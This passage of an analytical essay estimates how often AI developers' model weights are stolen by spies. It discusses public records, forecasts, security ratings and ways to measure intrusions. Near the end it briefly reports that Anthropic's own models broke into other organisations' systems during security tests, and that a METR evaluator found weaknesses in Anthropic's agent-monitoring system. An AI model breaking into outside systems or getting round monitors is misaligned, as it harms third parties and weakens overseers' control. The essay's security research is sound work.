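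AI developers are probably more attractive targets than a typical manufacturer, because a few files contain most of the value of a model that cost a great deal to train. According to Constantin, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that people have sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so. These attempts don't count as compromises, but they are a sign of interest.

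Developers also depend on many outsiders. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside firms, had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. Anthropic also runs its models in other companies' data centres, so a spy might reach the weights through a cloud provider. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues, as a best guess, that a partnership with Microsoft increased the number of attackers who could do so. A count of compromised developers might miss such an intrusion, because the compromised system would belong to the cloud provider.

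Security measures could also slow the development of models. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, suggests isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving staff less access. This trade-off is harder for AI developers than for makers of office software, because an AI developer might lose its lead if it is delayed by a few months.

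The rate of theft may be lower because a rival that can learn much of what it wants by questioning a model has less need to steal it. This may change, because Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as developers block other ways of copying their models.

AI tools may make borrowed rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2026) writes in its September threat report that AI has improved every stage of an attack, and that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication. Rates from 2022 or 2023 may therefore be too low for 2026. Analysts will also find it harder to tell which public intrusions are state espionage and which are crime, so the count of public espionage cases will be less reliable.

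### Security ratings and forecasts

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 4 December 2026 *Financial Times* report that both companies sit at or just below level 3. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. In its own August report, however, Anthropic conceded much the same weakness.

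A rating like this is evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed, but the rate of compromise, *r*, also depends on how often spies try. If half of serious attempts succeed, *r* is 1 when spies make two attempts a year and 0.1 when they make one every five years, even though the rating is the same.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts Chinese spies stealing the weights of the leading US model in early 2027. The fictional company notices the theft and tells the White House. The scenario predicts theft itself, but it gives no yearly probability to use in the formula for *r*.

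Forecasting questions about such events need to state whether they count all thefts or only those that become public, because the probabilities can be very different. Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance that a theft of one developer's weights will both happen and become public within a year. The rate of public thefts is then −ln(0.95), or 0.051 a year, and dividing by *q* gives the rate of all thefts. The yearly chance of a theft is 12% if *q* is 0.4, 40% if it is 0.1 and 82% if it is 0.03.

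Another weakness of forecasting questions that resolve on news reports is that they resolve as "no" when a theft goes unreported. Forecasters who expected secret thefts then look no more accurate than those who expected none, so track records on these questions are a poor guide to whose estimates of actual thefts to believe.

### Which new fact would help most

A regulator's count would remove much of the uncertainty about publicity. Suppose developers had to report every compromise they detected, and the regulator announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported four over 10 firm-years, or 0.4 per firm-year. Dividing by *d*, if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, puts *r* between 0.7 and 2. This is a threefold range before allowing for chance, compared with a more than thirteenfold range for *q* above, from 0.03 to 0.4.

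The count would be useful only if the law covered the right cases. A law that requires reports of stolen weights only when someone is injured would probably yield a count of zero. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that US law treat any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. That would cover stolen weights, but a case like the OpenAI forum breach, in which the hacker took research discussions, could still go unreported.

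An independent search for intruders would narrow the range more, because it can find compromises that the developers have missed. Suppose investigators examined five developers whose logs went back two years. That is 10 firm-years, the same amount as the public record for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the investigators might catch 80% of compromises, whereas perhaps 10% become public. If they found nothing, the upper limit for *r* would be

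3.69 / (0.8 × 10) = 0.46

compared with 3.7 from an empty public record. If they found two compromises, the estimate would be 0.25 a year, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.9. Investigators who caught only half of the compromises would still bring the upper limit down to 0.74.

Missing logs would limit any such search, and so would the searchers' own mistakes. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three (Anthropic, 2026). In August, the company found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had overlooked. The first search therefore caught at most three-quarters of the incidents, even though the models had not tried to avoid detection. Spies would try to hide, so investigators would need planted test intrusions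 here too.

Developers may resist giving outsiders that much access, but there is a partial precedent. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Looking for spies would require wider access and probably security clearances. The investigators could publish one total for all five developers, so no company would have to admit to a particular intrusion.

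Matching lists of known intrusions would help least, because there are so few AI developers that the lists would be short. For example, an intelligence agency might know of three cases and incident response firms two, with one case on both lists. The capture–recapture formula would give an estimated total of six, but one more match would halve it to three. The lists would also leave out undetected intrusions, which may be most of the total.
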